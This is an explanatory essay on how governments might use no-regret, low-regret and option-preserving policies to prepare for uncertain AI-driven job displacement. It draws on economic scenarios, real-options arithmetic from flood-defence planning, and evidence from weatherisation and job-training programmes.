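# No-regret and option-preserving policies for an uncertain AI economy

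## What must governments decide before they know how AI will change the economy?

No-regret and option-preserving policies are two ways for a government to prepare for a future it cannot predict. A no-regret policy has benefits that exceed its full costs in every scenario considered. An option-preserving policy is spending or legislation now that makes a later action possible, faster or cheaper without committing anyone to it. Officials planning for floods and epidemics used both ideas before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence.

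No-regret and option-preserving approaches have entered AI policy because economists disagree about when AI will change the economy and whether the change will be small, large, or larger than any earlier technology caused. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. An insurer can set a price without knowing which houses will burn down because it can estimate how many will, but a finance ministry has no comparable estimate for AI's effects on the economy.

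### Three versions of 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, which AI can either help workers do faster or take over. The model limits this to "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62% of US workers. Unemployment in the model comes from the time it takes people who lose these jobs to move into other work, such as a software engineer becoming an electrician.

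The scenarios differ in how widely AI spreads and how badly it affects workers. In the modest scenario, AI reaches 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and automates half of those, and one new task for people appears for every two automated. In the extreme scenario, AI reaches 30% of tasks and automates 90% of those, and no new tasks for people appear.

| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
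|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Labour's share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, is lower in the extreme scenario than it would be without AI. Workers as a group earn almost exactly the same, while income from capital is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level. In the modest scenario, cognitive workers' total pay is only 0.3% below that level, so there is almost nothing to compensate.

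Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three scenarios and hold that nobody can yet rule out any of them. Their model leaves out recessions, advanced robots, and the fall in consumer spending when many people lose their jobs. Leaving out the fall in spending probably makes the extreme scenario too mild, since people without wages buy less and other employers then lay off staff too.

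Other economists consider the extreme scenario implausible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss double-digit growth in the next decade. Moll lists five things that would all have to go right, including faster adoption than for any previous technology and enough demand to absorb the extra output. Moll was also one of the economists who commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of these reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

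Anthropic sells the technology it is modelling. Nolan cites figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, in which 43.8% of US businesses pay for Anthropic's products and 39.8% for those of its rival OpenAI. AI companies supply many of the scenarios and policy proposals in this field, and they gain when investors believe the technology is powerful and when governments choose remedies that leave them free to keep selling it. This commercial interest is a reason to look hard at which remedies a company proposes and which it leaves out. It does not make the model's arithmetic wrong, and anyone can change the assumptions in Anthropic's online version and see the results.

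### How far apart the forecasters are

Scenarios do not specify when the AI that would drive them will arrive, and forecasters' dates for its arrival differ by more than twenty years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May. Panellists estimated whether and when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, gave a median date of 2047.

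The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a very different view on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they see a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The panel's milestone is stricter about price and commercial availability, which could explain a few years of the gap between the two groups but hardly two decades.

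There are reasons to distrust both forecasts. The panel's looks too slow. It expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026, but the testing organisation METR published a result of three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open. The forecasts from Lifland and colleagues have been unstable. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave only even odds of the AI researcher arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it.

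Even if people agreed on how capable AI will become, they could still disagree about its economic effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists considered a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks. They gave it a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected GDP to grow by about 3.5% a year. Anthropic's extreme scenario has growth more than four times as fast, with less capable machines. The economists cited slow adoption, the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, and an ageing population.

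### What the latest figures can tell a government

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports reactions from analysts ranging from celebration to alarm. One called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants work already has it.

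A single quarter's productivity growth is a noisy basis for planning. US productivity, or output per hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but it rose 2.1% over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* puts labour's share at a record low of 53% in the second quarter. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 56% in the substantial scenario in the table above, because the two use different measures. Korinek and colleagues start from 60% because it is the conventional value, and the relevant figure in their table is the fall from that level. A falling share fits all three scenarios, but it also fits the four decades of decline after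 1980, before the current wave of AI.

Layoff announcements are no clearer as evidence of AI's effect on jobs. US employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025, according to the Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*. But some of those employers may be "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts that reverse their overhiring during the pandemic.

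A government can be confident that mass unemployment has not arrived, but it cannot yet tell which path it is on, because the three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 data and almost all the divergence between them comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity are changing. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is near 12% by the start of 2030. On that timeline, a government that waited for clear evidence would have perhaps two years to design, pass and implement a response before then.

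### Four ways to respond

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sorts experts into the alarmed, the patient and the excited, and argues that the case for starting to act does not depend on knowing which group is right. Governments must still decide, for each possible measure, whether to carry it out now because it is worth having anyway, prepare it and hold it in reserve, commit to it in full, or leave it alone. Income support for displaced workers shows how these options differ. Displaced workers here are people who lose jobs or work because AI does their tasks instead. In the United States, the main programme for people who lose their jobs is unemployment insurance, which the states run.

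Many states run it on old computer systems. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, recounts that these systems buckled under the volume of pandemic claims, took months to put emergency extensions into effect and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Replacing them is a natural candidate for a no-regret policy. States process claims every week, so faster payment and less fraud have some value even if unemployment never leaves 4%. Whether the gains cover the full cost in every scenario is a stricter test than most lists of "no-regret" measures apply, and a measure that merely loses little in the worst scenario and gains in the others is a low-regret policy. (In machine learning "no-regret" has an unrelated meaning: it describes an algorithm whose average loss, over many rounds, comes to match that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.)

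An option-preserving policy would be a law, passed now, that lengthens unemployment benefits once unemployment reaches a stated level and costs nothing extra in benefits until then. It creates a standby authority, a legal power enacted in advance and used only when stated conditions are met. Economists call this a real option because it gives the government the right, but not the duty, to take a practical step later. The United States has had a partial version of such a law since 1970 in its Extended Benefits programme. Anthropic criticises the programme because it can start late and unevenly across states, and because Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of it.

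One example of a full commitment is a permanent monthly payment to every adult, starting next year. In the extreme scenario, households would have the money before the layoffs came. In the modest scenario, the Treasury would make the payments every year with little displacement to justify them, though voters might want them for other reasons. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also expected a universal basic income to lower labour force participation by two percentage points.

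Governments that wait without preparing spend nothing today and can in theory still choose any policy later, but they won't be able to carry it out quickly. A legislature that begins drafting when unemployment reaches 8% still has to agree on a bill, and the states then have to reprogram the same old computers.

### The parts of an option

The standby law requires no benefit payments until someone uses it, but the government must pay a premium to acquire the option and keep it usable. That premium covers drafting and passing the law, maintaining enough computing and staff to handle several times the normal number of claims, and testing the system periodically. A new claims system can therefore belong to two categories at once: the part that speeds up ordinary claims may pay for itself, while the spare capacity for a surge is a premium the government pays even if the surge never comes.

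Exercising the option here means starting the longer benefits, and a trigger is the measurable condition that starts or ends them. Anthropic proposes the unemployment rate as the main trigger, with its first package of measures tied to a rate of about 5% and its second to about 10%. It also wants governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share. They will need to, because the unemployment rate can be misleading. In November 2026 the rate improved because people stopped looking for work. When Korinek and colleagues reran their extreme scenario with wages that adjust freely, cognitive workers' pay was 42% below its no-AI path. Yet a benefit tied to the unemployment rate alone would never have started, because overall unemployment was 3.1%, lower than without AI.

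Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and its taking effect. Evidence from the pandemic suggests that longer unemployment benefits have a lead time of months. Other measures take far longer. Anthropic wants government-seeded investment accounts for every American, and argues that these must begin before disruption is visible because they need years to grow. If a measure's lead time exceeds the likely warning, the government must either start it early, on the evidence it has, or do without it.

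Both acting and waiting can have effects that are difficult or impossible to undo. People retire, move house and borrow because they expect a payment to be permanent, so a later government will struggle to withdraw it. Anthropic warns that some of its own short-term measures could entrench the link between income and employment when that link needs to loosen. The ability to act later would be worth little if governments could easily reverse their mistakes, but economists can put a rough value on it when mistakes are hard to reverse. The harm workers suffer while a government waits is just as hard to reverse. Korinek and colleagues cite research in which displaced workers who find new jobs lose ten to twenty percent of their pay, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation. If benefits take nine months to arrive, someone who sells the family home after four will not get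 it back.

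## How is the value of keeping an option open worked out?

Economists first put a value on the ability to act later when studying land development. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wilderness that a government could open to development. The wilderness's value is uncertain, people will learn more about it over time, and nobody can restore it once it is gone. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict development somewhat. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

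Fisher (1997) later explained in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that even a government with no dislike of risk, which cares only about the average outcome, should reach the same result. The OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis gives a numerical example in its chapter *Quasi-option value*. A government can clear a forest for farming now, or leave it standing for one period and find out whether it contains something valuable, such as useful genetic material. If it does, keeping the forest gives a total benefit of 320 and clearing it late gives 140. If it doesn't, keeping it gives 60 and clearing it late still gives 140.

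Suppose the two cases are equally likely. A government that has promised never to clear the forest gets 190 on average. A government that waits to learn which case is true before choosing gets 230, because it can still farm the land if the forest turns out to be ordinary. The extra 40 is the value of flexibility. If the government learned nothing during the delay, it would gain nothing by waiting.

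### The formula

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company with an opportunity to invest can invest today or hold on to the opportunity. In Fisher's statement of their model, the opportunity is worth the larger of those two things:

F₀ = max { V₀ − I , E[F₁] / (1 + r) }

V₀ is the present value of everything the investment will earn if the company makes it now, and I is the cost, which the company cannot get back. F₁ is what the opportunity will be worth next period, when the company knows more and can still decline to invest. E[F₁] is the average of F₁ over the possible outcomes, and dividing by 1 + r, where r is the interest rate, converts it into today's money.

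Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move to either 300 or 100, with equal chances, and stay there. A company that builds now earns 200 this year and an average of 200 a year afterwards. At an interest rate of 10%, those earnings are worth 2,200 today, which leaves a profit of 600. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend building on that basis.

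A company that waits a year builds only if the price has gone up. It loses this year's 200 but avoids owning a factory that cost 1,600 and earns 100 a year. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates that waiting is worth 773, or 173 more than building at once. It also calculates that a company that had to commit today to building next year, whatever the price did, would make only 545. So delay alone loses 55, and knowing the price before deciding gains about 227.

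Economists have argued about which of these gains should be called "option value". Environmental economists use the term for the 227, the benefit of learning to someone who is already waiting. Dixit and Pindyck use it for the 173, the gain over the best choice available today. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two were the same, but other economists found an error in his proof, and he later conceded that the two match only in special cases. Dixit and Pindyck's number is more useful to a finance ministry, which can always act today and needs to know whether waiting is better.

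### The Treasury's sea wall

In 2009 the UK Treasury adapted the method for officials planning flood defences. *Real Options Analysis*, from the climate research project MEDIATION, reproduces the Treasury's example, which compares two sea wall designs when high and low sea-level rise are equally likely. A fixed wall costs 75 and prevents 100 of flood damage if the rise is high, but none if it is low. The wall would either gain 25 or lose 75, an average loss of 25, so it isn't worth building.

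An upgradable wall costs 50 now. If the sea rises a lot, the government can later spend another 50 to raise the wall and prevent damage of 200. The Treasury counts these later sums at 0.8 of their face value, a discount factor shown in a slide by Mullan (2010) in *Cost-benefit analysis of climate change adaptation in the UK*. Upgrading is then worth 0.8 × (200 − 50) = 120. If the sea rises little, the government leaves the wall alone. With a 0.5 chance of a large rise, the design is worth 0.5 × 120 − 50 = +10 on average, so the Treasury should build it.

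The comparison overstates the value of flexibility, because the upgraded wall prevents twice as much damage as the fixed one. One way to correct for this is to value the upgradable wall as if the government had to upgrade it regardless of sea level, which gives −10. So 20 of the 35 points between the two designs come from being able to decide later, and the other 15 come from comparing different walls.

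HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2022)*, its manual for judging public spending, compares two designs of a river wall. There is a one-in-two chance that climate impacts will be high, in which case either design prevents damage of 170. The fixed wall costs 100 and has an expected net value of −15. The upgradable wall costs 60 for groundworks and another 50 for a later upgrade, which is 40 in today's money. Its expected net value is +5, because the government upgrades only if impacts are high. If the government had to upgrade regardless, the value would also be −15, so the whole gap of 20 comes from flexibility, the one-in-two chance of saving the 40. The upgradable wall costs more in total if impacts are high (110 instead of 100), and the government loses 60 if they are low.

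### Three responses to displacement

The same arithmetic works for displacement by AI. Suppose severe displacement has probability p and would do $200 billion of harm. The example uses invented numbers and ignores discounting. The government has three possible responses besides doing nothing.

It can run a full programme of income support from today, at a cost of 100. Households have the money before the layoffs come, so the programme averts all the harm. Its value is 200p − 100.

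The government can prepare by spending 10 now on a standby law and a payment system with enough capacity. If displacement comes, it spends 100 to launch the support. Some people lose their savings or homes before the first payment, so the programme averts 160 of harm instead of 200. The value of preparing is p × (160 − 100) − 10, or 60p − 10, where p is the probability of displacement.

Or it can spend nothing now and improvise. Launching still costs 100, but the programme averts only 120 because legislators have to write the law and the states have to rebuild their computers while people are already out of work. Improvising is worth p × (120 − 100), or 20p.

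| Chance of severe displacement | Full programme now | Prepare | Improvise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −80 | −4 | +2 |
| 25% | −50 | +5 | +5 |
| 40% | −20 | +14 | +8 |
| 50% | 0 | +20 | +10 |
| 80% | +60 | +38 | +16 |

Preparation averts 40 more harm than improvisation if displacement comes, and it costs 10 whether or not displacement comes. If p is the probability of displacement, preparation is better than improvisation when 40p is more than 10, so when p is above 25%. The full programme is better than preparation when 200p − 100 is more than 60p − 10, so when p is above about 64%. Between those two probabilities, preparing is the best response.

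At a 60% probability of severe displacement, the full programme gains 20 on average, but the government should still not adopt it, because preparing gains 26. If preparation were impossible, the full programme would beat improvising from a probability of about 56%. The chance to prepare raises that threshold to 64%, just as the chance to wait raises the threshold for the widget factory. In cost-benefit terms, the government should commit to the full programme only if its expected benefits are at least about 1.29 times its cost. Guthrie (2023) also expresses his investment rule for climate adaptation projects as a benefit-cost ratio that a project must exceed. He finds that the right threshold changes over time and depends on how fast the decision-maker thinks the climate is changing.

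The result is sensitive to how well governments improvise. If an improvised programme averted 140 instead of 120, preparing would be the best response only between 50% and 64%. If it averted less than the 100 it costs, improvising would not be worthwhile, and preparing would be from about 17%. Someone could therefore argue against paying for preparation without disputing the AI forecasts, by arguing that governments cope better in a crisis than people expect.

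### A system that may not start

The example has so far assumed that the prepared system works when needed. Suppose instead that it launches successfully with probability q, and that the government improvises if it fails. A successful launch is worth 60 and a failed one 20, and the government has spent the 10 either way. Preparing is then worth p × (60q + 20(1 − q)) − 10, or 20p + 40pq − 10. It beats improvising only if pq is more than 25%.

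If the probability of displacement (p) is 40%, the probability that the payment system launches when needed (q) must therefore be above 62.5% for preparing to be worthwhile. A system that starts three times out of four is worth its premium, but one that starts half the time is not, even though it would help whenever it did start. Unreliability also lowers the top of the range in which preparing is best, because a government that cannot trust its standby system has more reason to commit early. If the system launches 80% of the time, preparing is best for displacement probabilities between about 31% and 61%. If it launches only 45% of the time, preparing is not the best response at any probability of displacement.

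A government can raise q by testing the system periodically. Tests cost money, but a failed test shows officials what to repair before they need the system. At p = 40%, every ten percentage points of reliability are worth 1.6, so an annual drill that cost 0.5 and raised q from 60% to 75% would pay for itself over four years. An unused law with nobody assigned to run it probably has a low q, and no one will find out how low until the layoffs have begun.

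### When uncertainty is a reason to act sooner

The widget company waits because it cannot undo its investment. A government facing displacement risks irreversible losses whether it acts or waits. The OECD chapter describes the same conflict in climate policy, where nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions or reverse the warming that happens during a delay. Whether to act or wait depends on which loss is larger and which is harder to repair, so uncertainty about the future does not settle the choice by itself.

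Suppose the government in the example could cancel the full programme and recover half of its cost if displacement never came. The programme would then be worth 150p − 50, and it would beat preparing once the probability of displacement, p, reached about 44% instead of 64%. So anything that makes a commitment easier to undo, such as an expiry date that voters believe in, strengthens the case for committing early.

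*Sea Level Rise and Optimal Flood Protection under Uncertainty* (Prins, van der Ploeg and van den Bremer, 2025) models a planner who divides Dutch national output among consumption, productive capital and dykes. Raising dykes quickly costs disproportionately more than raising them slowly, so the country cannot simply wait until the water arrives to build them higher. In all the simulations, greater uncertainty about sea level leads the planner to build more flood protection.

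Their formula for flood risk suggests why. The yearly chance of a flood grows exponentially as the sea rises relative to the dyke. Suppose every half-metre of sea-level rise makes a flood ten times as likely. If the sea is certain to rise by half a metre, the risk goes up tenfold. If it is equally likely to rise by a metre or not at all, the average rise is the same, but the risk either goes up a hundredfold or stays the same, which averages to about fifty times the old risk. The average is higher because the second half-metre of rise adds much more risk than the first.

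Uncertainty about the economy works differently in the model, because it acts through the discount rate, the rate at which the planner marks down future benefits. Prins and colleagues derive it as

r* = ρ + (1/ψ − 1)(g − ½γσ²)

where ρ is impatience, g is expected growth, γ is aversion to risk and σ² measures how much the economy fluctuates. The remaining term, ψ, is the willingness to let consumption vary from one year to another. If ψ is below one, a more volatile economy lowers the discount rate, future floods count for more, and the planner builds more. If ψ is above one, the planner builds less, and at exactly one volatility has no effect on the rate. Economists do not agree on the value of ψ, so the model gives a firm answer only about the sea.

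This carries over to AI if the harm from displacement grows faster than displacement itself, and there are reasons to think it does. One laid-off accountant in a healthy city can find another employer, but ten thousand of them compete for the same few openings, and local shops lose business too. If harm grew only in proportion to the number of layoffs, uncertainty about that number would not by itself justify more protection.

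Uncertainty can, however, justify buying an option even when harm and layoffs do grow in step. If the government knew that displacement would do harm of exactly 80, the full programme would avert all of it at a cost of 100, and a prepared launch would avert about 64 at the same cost, so doing nothing would be best. If there were instead a 40% chance of harm of 200 and otherwise none, the average harm would still be 80, but preparing would gain 14, because the government would pay for a launch only if it was worthwhile. Uncertainty about the size of the harm therefore raises the value of being able to respond later, but not the value of the full programme, which is −20 in both cases.

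Expecting to learn more later is also a weaker guide than the wilderness example suggests. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) examines the claim that people who expect better information later should be more careful now, and finds that it holds for every kind of information only if their preferences belong to a restricted class. MEDIATION offers a rougher, practical rule. The method tends to support investing now when a project has large near-term benefits and planners can scale it up or down as they learn, and waiting when the benefits are distant and very uncertain. By that rule, a faster claims system, which also helps people who are unemployed today, should come before a permanent payment designed for 2035.

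### The conditions for using the method

Each of these calculations needs a probability, and the result depends heavily on it. In a model of dyke heights that MEDIATION describes, the prospect of learning more later hardly changed what planners should build now, while different beliefs about how fast the water was rising changed it a great deal. The OECD chapter reports something similar from a study of Costa Rican forests, where uncertainty justified more conservation but the value placed on the forest mattered considerably more.

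Experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different AI outcomes. *Real options for coastal adaptation*, from the Australian guidance service CoastAdapt, says real options analysis assumes that uncertainty is "dynamic rather than deep", so that time may resolve it. The current edition of the UK Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* recommends the technique for uncertain projects that are hard to reverse, but warns that estimating probabilities can introduce "spurious accuracy". Planners have long disagreed about whether to use probabilities at all under deep uncertainty.

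A more modest use of the arithmetic is to calculate the probability at which the decision changes, then ask whether the true probability is likely to be higher or lower. The Treasury calls such break-even numbers switching values, and the 25% and 64% above are examples. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 14% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and severe displacement might not follow. But if a government used them as rough stand-ins for p, it would improvise at 14% and prepare at almost any probability between 35% and 65%.

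The disagreement matters less to the decision if preparation becomes cheaper. With a premium of 5 instead of 10, preparing beats improvising once the probability exceeds 12.5%, so governments should prepare whichever group they believe. Finding cheaper ways to prepare may be a better use of officials' time than trying to settle who is right about AI.

The government must also learn of displacement in time to act on it. Suppose that clear evidence arrives so late that a prepared launch and an improvised one each avert 60 less than before. The prepared programme then averts 100, exactly what it costs to launch, and the improvised one averts 60. Neither is worth launching, so the 10 spent on preparation is lost. The only real choice is between a full programme now, which is worthwhile if p is above 50%, and nothing. Slow evidence therefore lowers the threshold for committing now from 64% to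 50%. This is awkward for AI policy, since the figures available in late 2026 do not distinguish a mild path from a severe one.

Finally, the option must still exist when the government needs it. Computers age, trained staff leave and legislatures repeal laws, so the premium is rarely a single payment. At p = 40%, the government should pay no more than 16 in total to have a working system instead of an improvised one. If it spends 10 at the start and 2 a year on upkeep, it reaches that limit after three years. If displacement could come only at the end of the fifth year, staying prepared would cost 20. The government would then do better on average to plan on improvising, although preparation would still be worth its cost if displacement did come. An option that is cheap to set up but expensive to maintain can therefore be a bad buy when nobody knows the date of displacement, even if displacement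 is fairly likely eventually.

HM Treasury adds that a later decision has value only if someone can enforce it, and that officials should not use flexibility as an excuse for delay. In the displacement example, a government that says it is keeping its options open but has not spent the 10 is improvising, which costs it 6 on average at p = 40%.

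## Which policies are truly no-regret?

Every sum in the displacement example needed a probability, and the experts cannot agree on one. A no-regret policy needs none, because it is worth adopting whatever the odds. A measure passes the test only if, for every scenario s on the government's list,

B(s) > C(s) + A(s) + O(s)

B is the benefit to society, C is the cost of the measure itself, and A is the cost of administering it, including finding the people it is meant for. O is the net gain the same money would have brought in another realistic use, such as lower taxes or better schools. Suppose a training course costs $5,000 per trainee plus $500 to administer, and raises each trainee's lifetime earnings by $6,000, a net gain of $500. The course fails if spending the same $5,500 on school tutoring would have produced a net gain of $1,500.

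### Low regret and least regret

A low-regret policy has an easier test to pass than a no-regret one, since it may lose a little in the worst scenario. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed another rule, called minimax regret. He defined regret as the gap between what a choice yields in a scenario and what the best choice for that scenario would have yielded. The planner works out the largest regret each choice could cause, then takes the choice for which it is smallest.

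The table applies Savage's rule to the three responses from the displacement example and adds a small reform worth $5 billion whatever happens. Figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Net benefit, no displacement | Net benefit, severe displacement | Regret, no displacement | Regret, severe displacement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme now | −100 | +100 | 105 | 0 | 105 |
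| Prepare | −10 | +50 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Improvise | 0 | +20 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Small reform | +5 | +5 | 0 | 95 | 95 |

Only the small reform is no-regret in the strict sense, but Savage's rule ranks it third because a government that did nothing else would miss a gain of 95 if displacement came. The rule ranks preparing first, which is low-regret because it loses 10 at worst. In practice the government could do both, since they don't compete.

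Savage's rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive under deep uncertainty, but it is very sensitive to the worst case considered. Suppose the analysis adds a scenario in which displacement does harm of 500 instead of 200. In that scenario the full programme would gain 400, and preparing, which averts four-fifths of the harm, would gain 290. Preparing would then have a maximum regret of 110, against 105 for the full programme, so the rule would switch to the full programme however unlikely the new scenario was.

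Whether a policy passes the strict test also depends on which scenarios it is tested against. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) looks for policies that hold up across four possible futures for the United States. In the worst of these, unemployment is two percentage points higher and labour force participation four points lower after thirty years. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment is near 12% by 2030. A retraining scheme could pass against the slower scenarios and fail against the faster one.

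### Home insulation, the standard example

Climate policy made the no-regret label popular, and home energy efficiency was its standard example. If insulation saves a household more on fuel than it costs, it is worth installing even if climate change turns out mild. Engineers' models routinely showed such savings, but households kept passing them up. Economists spent three decades trying to explain why, and offered theories about poor information, trouble borrowing, and short-sightedness.

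In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) tested a simpler explanation, that the savings are smaller than the models predict. They studied the US Weatherization Assistance Program, which has improved more than seven million low-income homes since 1976 at no charge to the occupants. The program pays only for work that passes a cost-benefit test based on engineering projections.

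The researchers randomly chose a quarter of about 30,000 Michigan households that seemed eligible. A firm experienced in door-to-door campaigns urged the chosen households to apply and helped with the application, making almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls. Participation rose from under 1% to about 6%. The campaign cost more than $1,000 for each extra home weatherised, and this cost, A in the formula, is easy to leave out.

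Because the campaign was assigned at random, any difference in energy use between the two groups comes from the extra homes weatherised. If the encouraged group used 0.75% less energy overall and had five more weatherised homes in every hundred, those extra homes must have saved about 15% on average.

The programme spent about $5,150 per home, most commonly on furnaces, insulation and sealing leaks. Energy use fell by 10–20%, which helps a poor family. But the savings were only about 30% of what the model had projected, and the work cost about twice what it saved. Fowlie and colleagues found no significant rise in indoor temperatures, so households turning up the heating does not explain the shortfall.

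If the households had paid for the work themselves, their annual return would have been −2.3%. The return to society was even lower, at −7.8% after counting the reduction in pollution, because part of what a household saves on its bill has to be paid by other energy customers. Avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide cost about $200, while the US government's estimate of the harm from a ton was about $38 at the time.

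The study covered the years after the 2009 stimulus law rapidly expanded weatherisation, and supporters of the programme argued that a rushed expansion in one state was a poor guide to the rest. They added that crews also fix unsafe furnaces and damp homes, so lower bills are only part of the benefit. A national evaluation by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for the Department of Energy, put the total benefits of the 2008 programme at about four times its cost, mostly from better health and safety. Fowlie and colleagues acknowledge that they measured air temperature but not the comfort of a less draughty room.

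These are decent reasons to weatherise poor families' homes, but they are a weaker defence of the no-regret label, because the original claim was that such work pays for itself through energy savings alone. Michigan was also not an isolated case, since a study of a different efficiency programme found gas savings at 29% of the projected level.

The Michigan programme lost money because its projections were wrong, and it would have done so in any climate scenario. Regulators had little means of noticing, because in 81% of US states with substantial efficiency programmes they used engineering projections to judge the savings. Lists of no-regret AI policies have the same gap. The policies are chosen to cope with uncertainty about AI, on the assumption that they work.

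### What the AI lists contain

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected ideas from outside economists and think tanks and classed some as policies for "nearly all scenarios". These included subsidies for employers who create formal trainee positions, tax changes to favour training, and the closing of corporate tax loopholes. Another was faster permits for data centres and power lines, which would directly benefit AI companies such as Anthropic. Anthropic did not endorse every idea.

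Its June 2026 framework is more of a commitment. For a baseline economy, with unemployment around 5% but a lot of movement between jobs, Anthropic recommends:

- investment accounts for every American
- wage insurance
- easier entry to licensed occupations
- tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff
- grants for training tied to particular employers
- better job-matching systems, including AI-powered platforms

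This list does not include permits. The investment accounts raise questions more about saving for a crisis than about helping workers now. Anthropic is fairly candid that the evidence on the other measures is mixed. The evidence also varies widely from one measure to another.

### Training

The National JTPA Study tested general job training in the US under the Job Training Partnership Act. In the late 1980s, it randomly chose which of about 21,000 applicants at 16 sites could enrol. Over the next 30 months, adult women who enrolled earned about 15% more than they otherwise would have, and adult men about 8% more. The benefits for adults exceeded the costs, but young people gained nothing on average, and the programme lost money on them.

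Congress replaced that law with the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), which the research firm Mathematica evaluated in the 2010s. Mathematica randomly assigned about 36,000 people in 28 local areas to one of three packages: basic services such as job listings, the same plus one-to-one help from staff, or both plus access to money for training. One-to-one help raised earnings, but adding the training money did not raise them further, at least within 30 months.

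Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) paid for up to three years of training for people who lost their jobs because of international trade. Applications went more or less by chance to stricter or more lenient investigators, which let the economist Benjamin Hyman compare otherwise similar people. According to Dynan and colleagues, he found that workers in the programme had higher wages and earnings over the following decade, though the gain in annual earnings faded by the end. Hyman suspects this was because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. Meyers and Besanko report in *Adjusting to Automation* that only 37% of the programme's trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for.

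Broad retraining is therefore not a no-regret policy. It sometimes works for adults, but a government can't count on it even in a mild scenario. Solon and Gramm go further in *Government Won’t Help AI Job Transition*, arguing that past transition programmes did little for workers while raising costs for everyone. The results for young people and for WIA training money fit that view, but the JTPA results for adults and the trials of training linked to specific industries don't.

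Sectoral training programmes screen applicants, teach skills for an industry that is hiring locally, and help with problems such as childcare or transport. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials and found that these programmes raised trainees' earnings by just over a tenth to more than a third. The gains lasted, and came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations.

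The trial results call for caution because they come from screened applicants, who may be easier to help than the average laid-off office worker. The trials also compare trainees with similar people who got no training, so they can't show whether a trainee took a job that someone else would have had. That risk matters little when employers are short of staff. But in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where AI creates no new tasks for people, large numbers of trainees would compete for a shrinking set of jobs. Sectoral training is probably worthwhile in mild scenarios, but nobody has evidence about it in severe ones.

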